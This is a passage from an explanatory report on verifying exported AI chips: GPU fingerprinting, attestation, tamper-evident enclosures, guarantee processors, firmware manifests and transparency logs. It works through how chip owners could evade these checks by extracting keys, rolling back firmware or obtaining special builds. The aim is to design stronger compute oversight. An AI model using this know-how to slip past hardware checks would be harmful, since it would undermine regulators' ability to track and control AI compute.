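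Registration looks practical. A regulator that wanted a new seed every week for five years would need 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, each GPU would need about 1.7 hours of testing before shipment, and many GPUs could run the test at once. The exporter would have to keep the seeds secret, because an owner who knew them could collect the answers before moving the chip.

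Using the fingerprint to locate a chip is much harder, and the study proposed this without testing it. To locate a chip within 1,000 kilometers, the verifier has to account for the reply time to within 10 milliseconds, or about 0.3% of a 2.9-second run. If the owner could run the calculation 1% faster than the verifier expected, the chip could be 2,900 kilometers farther away than it appeared. A separate, faster exchange would avoid this problem, but the verifier would then need another way to know that the same GPU had answered both. The obvious way is a secret key inside the GPU, which the fingerprint was supposed to replace.

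### What nobody has yet tested

No published account of these demonstrations describes a regulator running the verifier. NVIDIA runs it in Fleet Intelligence, and Alpay and Alpay checked their own measurements. A regulator would be the first to learn how often untampered chips across many countries fail attestation, because a prototype or a few rented machines can't show this.

A limited trial could measure that rate. If the false alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent chips is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. If 3,000 honest chips all passed, that would be strong evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fail. However, chips in one data center share a network and tend to fail together, so the trial would have to cover many sites.

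Nobody has demonstrated verification of a whole cluster for an outside party either. Fleet Intelligence checks many GPUs, but one at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a scheme for monitoring everything that enters or leaves a cluster, using passive splitters on its optical fibers and a gateway device that removes hidden signals from the traffic, but the scheme is still a specification. Developing a demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team, so money should not be the main obstacle.

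The most important missing test is against a hostile owner. In the experiments described here, whoever controlled the machine either cooperated or had no reason to cheat. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* says establishing security would probably take several rounds of attack and repair, and that knowledge of the GPU's internal design would help greatly.

The company Lucid Computing is preparing a test of this kind. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each that continue to run the institute's normal work. Lucid will add hardware to verify where the GPUs are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. One addition is a separate board that starts before the server, checks the server's firmware and signs the power readings, so the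 power data would no longer depend on trusting the host.

The institute will run the attacks, and Lucid Computing will not see the test plan in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. To succeed, the system must detect an unauthorized change in the GPUs' location and estimate computing work from power use to within 10%, and Lucid must fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find.

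The project has no results yet. Even if it succeeds, it will cover only 16 GPUs at an institute that volunteered, and Lucid acknowledges that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000. But the attackers would have physical access and independent control of the test, so the test would be closer to a regulator's situation than anything demonstrated so far.

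## Whether existing chips are secure enough or new hardware is needed

Every check described so far assumes that a chip's secret key has never left the chip. Those who favor existing chips think extracting keys is too difficult or expensive to do on a scale that matters. Those who want new hardware point out that manufacturers do not promise that their commercial designs will stop an owner from extracting the key.

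### What commercial designs leave out

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward confidential computing with very low overhead, even if that means less resistance to physical attacks. Confidential computing slows a small language model by less than 7% and a large one hardly at all. But the survey concludes that a verifier must judge a machine's physical surroundings separately from its attestation.

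The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise notes that the threat models of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. Academic designs often exclude them too. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about AI models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and treats physically swapping GPUs as out of scope, although a smuggler might swap them.

Customers can easily miss this exclusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article, collected public statements that imply more protection than the manufacturers promise. Anthropic, for example, wrote that such an environment "includes protections against physical attacks."

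In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company used physical access and inexpensive equipment to obtain attestation keys from fully updated server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the work covers its recent Xeon processors, but says the result does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope.

*πCreds* (2026) states that extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees." Whoever holds the key can vouch for an unprotected machine, even one with another manufacturer's processor. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a full fix requires changes to the processor hardware, so an update cannot repair machines already in use. As a partial remedy, it proposes that organizations endorse their own machines, so that a key from an unknown machine is not enough. In the export example, the organization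 is the one being checked, so the exporter or regulator would have to provide the endorsement.

The result also undermined assurances about NVIDIA GPUs attached to these processors. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud computing, explains that when a protected virtual machine uses a GPU, trust in both the virtual machine and the GPU depends on the main processor. NVIDIA's reports also did not identify the virtual machine that a GPU was serving, so a genuine report from one GPU could be used as evidence about another. Binding the GPU's report to its host fixes this second weakness.

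However, the published accounts do not describe anyone extracting a key from a GPU. A regulator checking an H100's identity and firmware version does not rely on the main processor's key, so the 2025 result alone would not let a data center forge them. It is still a warning, because nobody has publicly shown that a GPU's key is much harder to extract. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) also reports that researchers recovered the root secret of an older AMD server processor using only software, without physical access.

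### What one extracted key buys

The main defense of existing chips is that defeating one chip's security is different from smuggling thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) makes a similar distinction. A thief who wants an AI model may need to break into only one device, whereas an owner evading limits on chip use may have to modify thousands. How much one key helps a smuggler depends on which keys the verifier accepts.

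| The verifier accepts | What the owner can do with one extracted key |
|---|---|
| Any genuine key, any number of times | Answer for all 1,000 chips |
| Any genuine key, but only once per check | Answer for one chip, with a key that could come from a broken or discarded GPU |
| Only the 1,000 enrolled keys, each once per check | Answer for the one enrolled chip that held the key |

A single success lets the owner sell the whole shipment under the first rule, but hides only one chip, or 0.1% of the shipment, under the third. Enrollment also limits the damage if someone steals a key that can certify other keys, because a newly certified key would not be on the regulator's list.

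The owner then has to consider the cost of each key. Suppose an attempt costs c, ruins the chip with probability f and otherwise succeeds, and the chip is worth V. One successful extraction takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average, so

expected cost per key = (c + fV) / (1 − f)

To illustrate with invented figures, if each attempt to extract a key cost $10,000 and had a 20% chance of ruining a $30,000 chip, each key obtained would cost $20,000 on average. A smuggler would lose money unless buyers abroad paid at least that much above the legal price. Extracting 100 keys would also ruin about 25 chips, which would stop responding to the regulator. Those 25 would be a somewhat noticeable addition to the 50 or so that stop responding for innocent reasons in the earlier example.

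The same figures are much less reassuring for a treaty. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with export controls. At $20,000 each, keys for that many chips would cost about $41 million, which a state could easily afford. The cost per key would probably also fall with practice.

Enrollment is a more useful protection than revocation, the other common reply. Revocation works only if someone finds out that a key has leaked, and a smuggler would keep a leak secret, unlike university researchers, who publish their results. If a method of extracting keys worked on every H100, a regulator could not simply revoke all the keys, because honest owners would no longer be able to prove anything about their chips.

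### Adversary tiers and tamper evidence

Ansari prefers tamper evidence to unbreakable hardware because the right standard depends on who is attacking, and sorts adversaries into three tiers.

| Tier | Adversary | Realistic attacks | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies evading license costs or reporting rules | Mostly through firmware and software | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
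| 2 | Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| 3 | States with specialized semiconductor laboratories | Full reverse engineering, or compromise of the supply chain | Make sure that attacks leave evidence |

Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to modify thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture. Modifying chips individually may be implausible if it requires a laboratory, but the October 2025 attack needed only inexpensive equipment. Ansari's boundary between the first two tiers therefore seems to overrate the security of existing chips. The defendants in the dummy-server case allegedly helped divert billions of dollars' worth of equipment, and a group with that much money at stake could hire people to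 attempt a physical attack.

Petrie and Aarne also distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who are willing to break an agreement openly. A company that cheats covertly can tell only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knows could report it. (Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of employees.) A state could assign hundreds of specialists, but it would still have to avoid leaving traces if it wanted to appear compliant.

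Manufacturers of security hardware distinguish between tamper resistance, which makes interference difficult; tamper evidence, which leaves a visible trace; and tamper response, in which the device acts when it detects interference, for example by erasing its keys. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small security module encased in epoxy, which resists tampering. The epoxy would also count as tamper evidence if it could be inspected, but it sits inside a closed case, so the seal on the case has to provide the evidence.

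Tamper evidence therefore needs an inspector. Suppose the owner has extracted keys from 100 of the 1,000 chips, and an inspector asks to see 30 chips picked at random. If the inspector always notices a broken seal or a missing chip, the chance of catching the owner is about 96%. If the inspector recognizes only half of the tampered chips, the chance is still nearly 80%. But if the owner tampered with a single chip, the inspector has only a 3% chance of picking it. Random inspection is therefore likely to catch the large-scale cheating that matters most for export controls, but it offers little protection when one compromised chip is enough.

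The inspector also has to recognize good forgeries of the seals. Petrie and Aarne say that people have reportedly defeated some older arms-control seals, and suggest combining seals with the cameras that data centers already have. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, with results usable in one to three years. An export regulator could therefore add seals to servers that hold existing H100s without waiting for a new chip.

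### A separate guarantee processor

Seals would not remove the need to trust NVIDIA's proprietary firmware. Petrie and Aarne would move that trust to a "guarantee processor", the extra processor they proposed with Ammann and Dalrymple. It would observe an AI chip, check claims about the chip's work and sign the results. Its designers could publish everything about it because it would be simpler than a GPU and contain none of the GPU's trade secrets.

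The processor's position determines how much reliable information it can get. A device plugged into a spare slot could read the GPU's memory, but a hostile owner might feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore favor an "interlock," a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter or leave the accelerator. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had already listed an accelerator interlock among the possible inputs to a "compliance processor."

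1. Data and instructions arrive at the interlock in encrypted form.
2. The interlock decrypts them and holds them briefly in a buffer, where the guarantee processor can read them.
3. The accelerator receives them and does its work.
4. The results leave through the interlock, which encrypts them so that only approved devices can read them.
5. The guarantee processor signs a statement based on what passed through.

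The interlock could treat the accelerator as a black box, so the regulator would have to trust the interlock and the enclosure around it, but not the accelerator's own report. The same design could work with accelerators from several manufacturers.

The disadvantage is that the interlock must keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so

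share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Position of the interlock | Traffic on an H100 | Work needed, as a share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB per second | About 11% |
| On the links to neighboring GPUs | 900 GB per second | About 3% |
| On the link toward the wider network | 128 GB per second | About 0.5% |

These are rough estimates, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. Ansari describes how much passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor would reduce performance as an open engineering question. There has been some progress on encrypting the links between GPUs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew only that NVIDIA had suggested it might be possible for Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes those links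 as encrypted in confidential-computing mode.

Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the data center, for a first version. Operators can replace it without redesigning the GPU, modern cards already contain encryption hardware, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary. But traffic between directly linked GPUs does not pass through the network card, so those GPUs would have to share one enclosure. Large cloud companies might also have to replace custom network hardware, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be costly.

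Designers could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open designs for a root of trust. RISC-V International's *Research consortium sets standards in the field of open source hardware* describes a European group that designed and manufactured a prototype open-source security chip within two years. None of these is a complete guarantee processor, which would also need access to the accelerator's data path, a reliable clock and enough computing power to check some of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a suitable open design would take 10 to 40 person-years.

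### The enclosure

The guarantee processor and the accelerator would sit together in a sealed enclosure. Otherwise, an owner could separate them, and the processor's statements would no longer be evidence about the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for a regulator who wants truthful reports and can carry out inspections. A treaty that must restrain a state even after that state openly defects would need an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can bypass the rules.

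One type of enclosure has a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and sensors raise an alarm if the mesh's electrical properties change. Another derives the signing key from physical traits of the wall, so damage to the wall also destroys the key. The second type needs no battery, but reconstructing the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks. With either type, each device could send a frequent signal that its enclosure is intact, and the regulator would investigate any device that stopped sending it.

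Such enclosures already protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. As of April 2025, four products from two companies held the highest rating under the US government's standard for these devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

AI accelerators are harder to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. Accelerators also fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 1,850 GPU-days. At that rate, a sealed server with 8 GPUs would have an interruption about every 230 days, and a sealed rack with 72 about every 26 days. Many interruptions need no repair, but a large enclosure would need spare GPUs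 inside it or a trustworthy procedure for opening it.

### Timelines and the hardware built so far

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer built the guarantee processor into its accelerators, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Changing the designs would take 1 to 4 years, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their usefulness. If the manufacturer began in December 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 5.5 to 8 years, with 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for widespread use.

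Petrie and Aarne thought a version for existing accelerators could take 2 to 4 years if integration turned out to be easy, and they suggested a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Their goal was to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. The hardware described in public by late 2026 makes that look unrealistic:

- Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use at high resolution. It does not sit on the data path.
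- Lucid Computing plans to include a prototype of a programmable network card in its 16-GPU test, but says plainly that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.
- The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h.
- BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes bench tests in which an older GPU was physically destroyed as a possible tamper response. Some arrangements failed, and a product would need safety certification.

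No public account describes a working interlock and enclosure around a current accelerator. Lucid also cites a progress review in which another organization, Amodo, rated physical security and audits as "not on track."

Researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose monitoring existing data centers instead of waiting for new chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues against making the accelerators themselves trustworthy. The related working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes adding off-the-shelf monitoring equipment, with guards and inspectors to check the wiring. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for enclosures, sensors and related defenses would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. That estimate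 excludes the guards and inspectors, whom a rival state would have to admit. Even so, this approach looks more realistic than a new accelerator for an agreement needed within two or three years.

New hardware also depends on the cooperation of a few manufacturers. Ansari warns that governments can require changes to chips only while a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. The SL5 standard advises organizations to approach accelerator vendors during product design, because it is too late to gain influence over the product afterwards.

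### If the signature algorithm weakens

A physical attack yields one key at a time, but a mathematical weakness in the signature algorithm might let someone calculate private keys from public ones. Anyone with the regulator's list of 1,000 public keys could then forge answers from every chip, and revoking keys would not help.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, 2026, made this possibility less remote. Each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the signatures in AI chips are affected.

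A company can replace a weak algorithm on a website with a software update, but Ansari notes that replacing one built into hardware can mean replacing the hardware. The H100's fused identity key has this problem, and so would the licensing circuits proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Those circuits would use ECDSA, a widely used signature method that a large quantum computer could break, and their public keys would be permanently wired into the chip.

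Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to use quantum-resistant signatures, both for its own statements and for approving updates. They cite work by the company zeroRISC on post-quantum secure boot for OpenTitan. Secure boot only requires the chip to check the manufacturer's signatures, but attestation also requires it to make its own. Promwad, an engineering company, describes a 2026 demonstration that kept the trust anchor separate from the component that runs the cryptography. This separation could make it easier to change the algorithm later.

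A regulator would have to move chips already in use to post-quantum keys while the old signature algorithm is still secure. New firmware might create a post-quantum key inside each H100, and the old identity key could sign a certificate for it. The regulator would then add the new key to its list. Once the old algorithm is broken, the old key's signature would no longer prove that the new key is genuine, so an inspector would have to enroll every chip again in person. NVIDIA should therefore say whether the H100's security processors can create and protect a post-quantum key. If they cannot, the only remedies are added hardware or new chips.

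## How a verifier knows that the firmware is acceptable

Suppose the keys in the 1,000 exported H100s are safe, every chip returns a fresh, correctly signed report, and the verifier finds that the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. The regulator then knows that the chips started firmware that NVIDIA listed, but not what the firmware does. It could have a flaw that lets an owner falsify later reports, or a hidden function that NVIDIA added for one customer. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a software hash is meaningful only if it is linked to something concrete, such as an audit.

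### Reference manifests

Manufacturers supply reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. NVIDIA generates one with each build of its driver or VBIOS, signs it and puts it on a public download service. The values cover the GPU's hardware configuration, its firmware, its state after startup and some settings that can change while it runs. They also cover "signed opaque data," which NVIDIA describes only as proprietary data structures.

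As of April 2025, NVIDIA's GPU manifests used the Trusted Computing Group's format. Employees of NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Google contributed to the group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024). A newer format, CoRIM, should make it easier for one verifier to handle chips from many manufacturers. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, but it is an Internet Engineering Task Force draft and not yet a standard.

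NVIDIA already uses CoRIM for network hardware. A wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describes the contents of the manifest for one firmware release for the ConnectX-7 network card. The manifest has only five reference values: a version number for the layout of the measurements, and a 64-byte hash for each of four stages of firmware. The values name NVIDIA as the vendor but don't name the product, so a verifier has to work out the product from the file's identifier. The format has also changed since NVIDIA adopted it, and the file needed manual edits before it was displayed on the page. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its network manifests still follow draft 6 of the CoRIM specification, whereas Birkholz and colleagues reached draft 11 in July 2026.

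CoRIM's most useful feature for a regulator is its record of who vouches for each reference value. Manufacturers, distributors and even device owners can supply these values. When a chip's measurement matches one of them, the verifier records the signer's name beside the measurement, and its policy can require a particular signer. A regulator could therefore accept a firmware hash only if both NVIDIA and an independent laboratory had signed it. The regulator would also have to exclude manifests signed by the data center.

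### Corrections, revocation and rollback

Reference values can be wrong. The Hopper GPUs with repaired memory channels failed attestation because older drivers did not recognize the repair as legitimate. NVIDIA listed five affected driver releases and told customers to upgrade to version 550.127.05 or later. With CoRIM, the manufacturer can also correct such errors by adding the missing value to a set and raising the set's revision number, without changing the firmware. The manufacturer can also mark a new set as replacing an old one, which verifiers must then disregard. This way, an honest data center with a good reason to stay on an older driver would not have to upgrade just to pass.

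If a manifest is found to be untrustworthy, NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the online service that verifiers query before relying on a manifest. But the ConnectX-7 certificate, for example, is valid for 15 years and seems to cover manifests for the whole product, so revoking it would also remove the reference values for sound releases. CoRIM allows reference values to describe undesired states as well as desired ones, so a regulator could instead publish a signed list of forbidden firmware.

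Such a list would also help with rollback, in which an owner reinstalls an old version that has a known flaw. The old manifest is still genuine and its hashes still match. The chip can block the downgrade. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that servers with version 1.8.0 or later of the HGX Hopper firmware do not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier. That could mean the hardware blocks the old version, or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it. A regulator should find out which, and set its own minimum version either way.

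Gloria Z argues that once a manufacturer has patched a vulnerability, everyone should immediately consider machines on older versions insecure. This is sound security advice, but as a rule for exported chips, it would cause all 1,000 compliant H100s to fail on the day of the patch. A regulator could allow, say, 30 days for the update and treat reports from the old version as weaker evidence in the meantime.

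### What the hash is a hash of

A verifier can easily misunderstand what a match means. NVIDIA's "driver" measurement, for example, covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU but not the driver itself. The user who started the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* had assumed that the manifest contained hashes of NVIDIA's kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system's kernel, and was surprised when a modified module passed.

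The thread doesn't show whether the person who explained this result worked for NVIDIA, but the explanation matches NVIDIA's documentation. The documentation's list of measured components includes "Driver UCodes," the driver microcode that the GPU loads and executes, but not the kernel modules.

The check therefore worked as designed, but its name was misleading. The user concluded that the main processor's attestation would have to cover the kernel driver, for example by measuring the disk image that contains it. A regulator who wants to know only a chip's identity and firmware version can ignore this gap, but the gap would matter if a rule relied on the driver for something else, such as counting the chip's operations.

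The manufacturer also decides what to leave out. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the manifests for network devices list only measurements that affect the device's security. A treaty might limit something that doesn't affect security in this sense, such as connection speed. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found similar gaps when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI. Settings and startup options that change the software's behavior must be measured, or an operator can undermine the whole system without breaking a hash function. A regulator should ask NVIDIA what each of the H100's 64 measurement records covers, and which settings no record covers.

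### Reproducible builds

Once a regulator knows what the chip measured, it can ask what that code does. The most direct answer would come from public source code and a reproducible build:

1. The manufacturer publishes the source code, along with the exact version of every tool and library that it used.
2. An outsider compiles the code in the same way.
3. The outsider hashes the result and compares it with the reference value.

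If the hashes match, the firmware on the chip came from that source code, so anything reviewers learn from the code applies to the chip. Without this step, the manufacturer could publish harmless code and ship something else. Even a date stored in the compiled file changes the hash, and Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are still unusual. Developers often use a build service instead, which compiles the code and signs a statement about where the file came from, but the regulator then has to trust that service.

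A regulator can't use either method on an H100's firmware, because NVIDIA has not published the source code. Gu and colleagues cite proprietary components and undocumented functions as obstacles to studying NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA has published a good deal of other code, but mostly code that the GPU doesn't measure:

| Component | Public source code? | In the GPU's signed measurements? |
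|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules of the driver | Yes, in the open version | No |
| NVIDIA's attestation toolkit | Yes | No |
| VBIOS | No | Yes |
| Firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | No | Yes |

Researchers can still examine the compiled firmware that comes with each driver, but this is much slower than reading source code, and they can easily miss something.

NVIDIA may never publish all of its firmware, which contains trade secrets. Publishing only the code that measures and signs would be a partial solution. In a GPU built around Caliptra, the open root of trust that AMD helped create, outsiders could check the part that produces the evidence even if the rest stayed secret.

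### Review by a laboratory

The manufacturer can also show its source code to a laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. Large cloud companies used to commission such reviews separately and keep the results to themselves. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware, introduced a common program, SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Under SAFE, an approved laboratory examines the firmware and signs a short statement that anyone can read (Bryankel, 2023, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*).

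Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the laboratory's side.

1. The laboratory checks the manufacturer's threat model, a description of the attacks that the device should withstand, or writes one if none exists.
2. It studies the source code, circuit diagrams and internal documents. Scope 1 covers flaws in a single component, Scope 2 adds the interactions between components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks.
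3. It gives the manufacturer a detailed report, and later tests the fixes.
4. If the manufacturer asks, the laboratory writes a short report for publication.

A regulator would want Scope 3, since the chip's owner is the possible attacker. Kondziela and colleagues found, after fairly little work, that a recent device's secure boot might not withstand physical interference.

A SAFE review does not give firmware a pass or fail. A published report shows that a laboratory reviewed a particular release and lists the problems that remained. The manufacturer decides whether to publish the report, so if a release has no published report, a regulator cannot tell whether the laboratory found something embarrassing or never reviewed it. An export license could solve this problem by requiring the manufacturer to send the regulator every report, including the detailed ones.

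Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion set of requirements against which a SAFE laboratory can check a design, so its report can confirm that a device complies with them. But these requirements are for secure hardware, and reviewers looking for mistakes may overlook a function that someone hid on purpose. The reviewers' task also doesn't include checking whether the firmware would report accurately to a regulator. For oversight, the laboratory's instructions would need to include that check.

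Laboratories have reviewed some relevant hardware. AMD was among the first companies to try a short public report, for its MI300X line of GPUs, and NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's firmware. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced that the H100 had met the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard at Level 2, the second-lowest of four levels. That standard concerns the chip's cryptographic functions, so the certificate provides little evidence about the rest of the firmware.

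Laboratory review fits well with attestation, because the laboratory can sign the hash of the release it examined. Bryankel wrote that Intel would demonstrate such a link in October 2023. The main practical difficulty is that every new release has a new hash. Kondziela and colleagues limit follow-up reviews to what has changed, but a data center that installs an urgent security patch may still have to run unreviewed firmware for a while.

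### How a transparency log works

A review of one release doesn't help if a data center is secretly running another. A transparency log addresses this problem. It is a public list of firmware releases, and its operator can add entries but cannot remove or change them without detection. Web browsers have relied on similar logs for years to expose fraudulent website certificates.

The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With four entries, A to D, the calculation is:

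left = hash(hash(A), hash(B))

right = hash(hash(C), hash(D))

root = hash(left, right)

Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. To prove that C is there, the operator supplies hash(D) and the value of "left." The verifier hashes C, calculates "right" and then the root, and compares the result with the published root, without downloading A, B or D. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, small enough to send with every attestation report.

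A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The new root is then hash(old root, hash of the new half). The operator supplies the hash of the new half, and the verifier combines it with the old root it saved earlier. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes can require more hashes, but the proof stays short.

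A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for everybody else, each with valid proofs. Independent witnesses prevent this by signing a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root they signed. Verifiers reject any root without enough signatures. If there are n witnesses and a root needs k signatures, two conflicting roots need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one corrupt witness could be enough to get both roots accepted. A threshold of four raises the number to three, but the log then stalls if two witnesses are offline. Two treaty partners could each run a witness and require both signatures, so that neither would have to trust the other's witness.

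### What a log reveals and what it misses

Suppose an employee with access to NVIDIA's signing keys makes a special firmware build for one data center to conceal part of its chips' work. The build has a valid signature, so secure boot accepts it. The employee also signs a manifest for the build and privately gives the manifest to whoever runs the verifier. Without a log, the attestation report would pass. A verifier that requires an inclusion proof would reject the build unless someone had logged it, and NVIDIA, competitors and other governments could see a logged build.

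However, a log doesn't protect against a flaw in the firmware that everyone receives, because the flawed release would have a valid entry and a valid proof. The Trusted Computing Group says that a log stops an operator from quietly deploying a malicious build but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. If the log contains only hashes, nobody can inspect the software, and a malicious build could pass for a routine update. The operator should therefore publish the firmware files too, and someone has to check every new entry. Even then, the log relies on the chip's root of trust to measure the firmware accurately.

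### Apple and Google

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, is the most complete version of this idea in service. *Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024) describes a design in which the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Apple promised to publish the software, including some low-level firmware in readable form, within 90 days of adding a release to the log. The delay lets a company fix flaws before revealing them, but a harmful release could run for almost three months before outsiders could study it. A regulator should insist on seeing the software before the chips may run it.

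The software has had serious flaws despite the log. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reported that a researcher received $150,000 for showing that a faulty check during server startup could expose data from users' requests. A log can't prevent this kind of fault, but Apple does at least give researchers software to examine and pay them for what they find.

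In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, where it runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple's transparency rules apply to every component, from firmware to applications, and that Apple will publish all binaries (compiled files). Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware, which resembles a regulator's list of exported chips. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google also wrote an open-source version of the software that runs the host machines, so that outsiders can inspect it.

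If Apple applies these rules to the GPUs' own firmware, this will be the first large test of the approach on the kind of chip that export controls cover. The announcement does not mention GPU firmware specifically, and Apple planned to introduce the protections gradually.

Google's own service gives outsiders less to check. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes hashes of its application programs in a ledger before they handle any traffic, and that an outside auditor has reviewed the design. But Google's servers check one another against internal reference values, and a user's device verifies only the first server in the chain. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. A regulator in the user's position would have to trust Google about the firmware on its AI chips.

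### A log for GPU firmware

No GPU manufacturer is known to run a public log of its firmware. NVIDIA describes its manifest service as a central repository for hosting files. A verifier can use the signatures to confirm that a manifest came from NVIDIA, but NVIDIA describes no way to detect a manifest that it had quietly replaced or given to only one customer. NVIDIA's announcement about Apple's service mentions attestation but no log.

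NVIDIA's manifest service has a public index of every manifest it offers, as the IETF page shows. An outside organization could check the index every day, copy each new manifest into its own log and have witnesses sign the log's root. A regulator's verifier would then accept only reference values from that log. This would need no change to the chips and no cooperation from NVIDIA beyond the service it already runs. The log would expose special builds and altered manifests, but most entries would still be hashes of code whose source only NVIDIA can read.

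## How far the manufacturer can be trusted to vouch and to verify

Laboratories and public logs can limit what NVIDIA does with firmware. But NVIDIA certifies the chips' keys, publishes the reference values, answers revocation queries and offers to run the verifier. It can therefore be both the endorser that vouches for a chip and the verifier that evaluates the chip's report.

### Five powers in one company

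| Power | What a mistaken, coerced or self-interested manufacturer could do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying identity keys | Certify a key that is in no chip, or keep a copy of a real chip's key | A regulator with a list of exported keys would reject a new one, but nobody would see that a copy exists |
| Signing firmware | Approve a build that reports false measurements | Nobody, from the report alone |
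| Publishing reference values | Accept a special build, or omit a legitimate one so that honest chips fail | Anyone who archives the published files |
| Running revocation | Leave a stolen key valid, or cancel a customer's good certificates | The owner would notice a cancellation, but an omission could stay hidden |
| Running the verifier | Pass a bad report, or fail a good one | Anyone who has the original evidence and repeats the checks |

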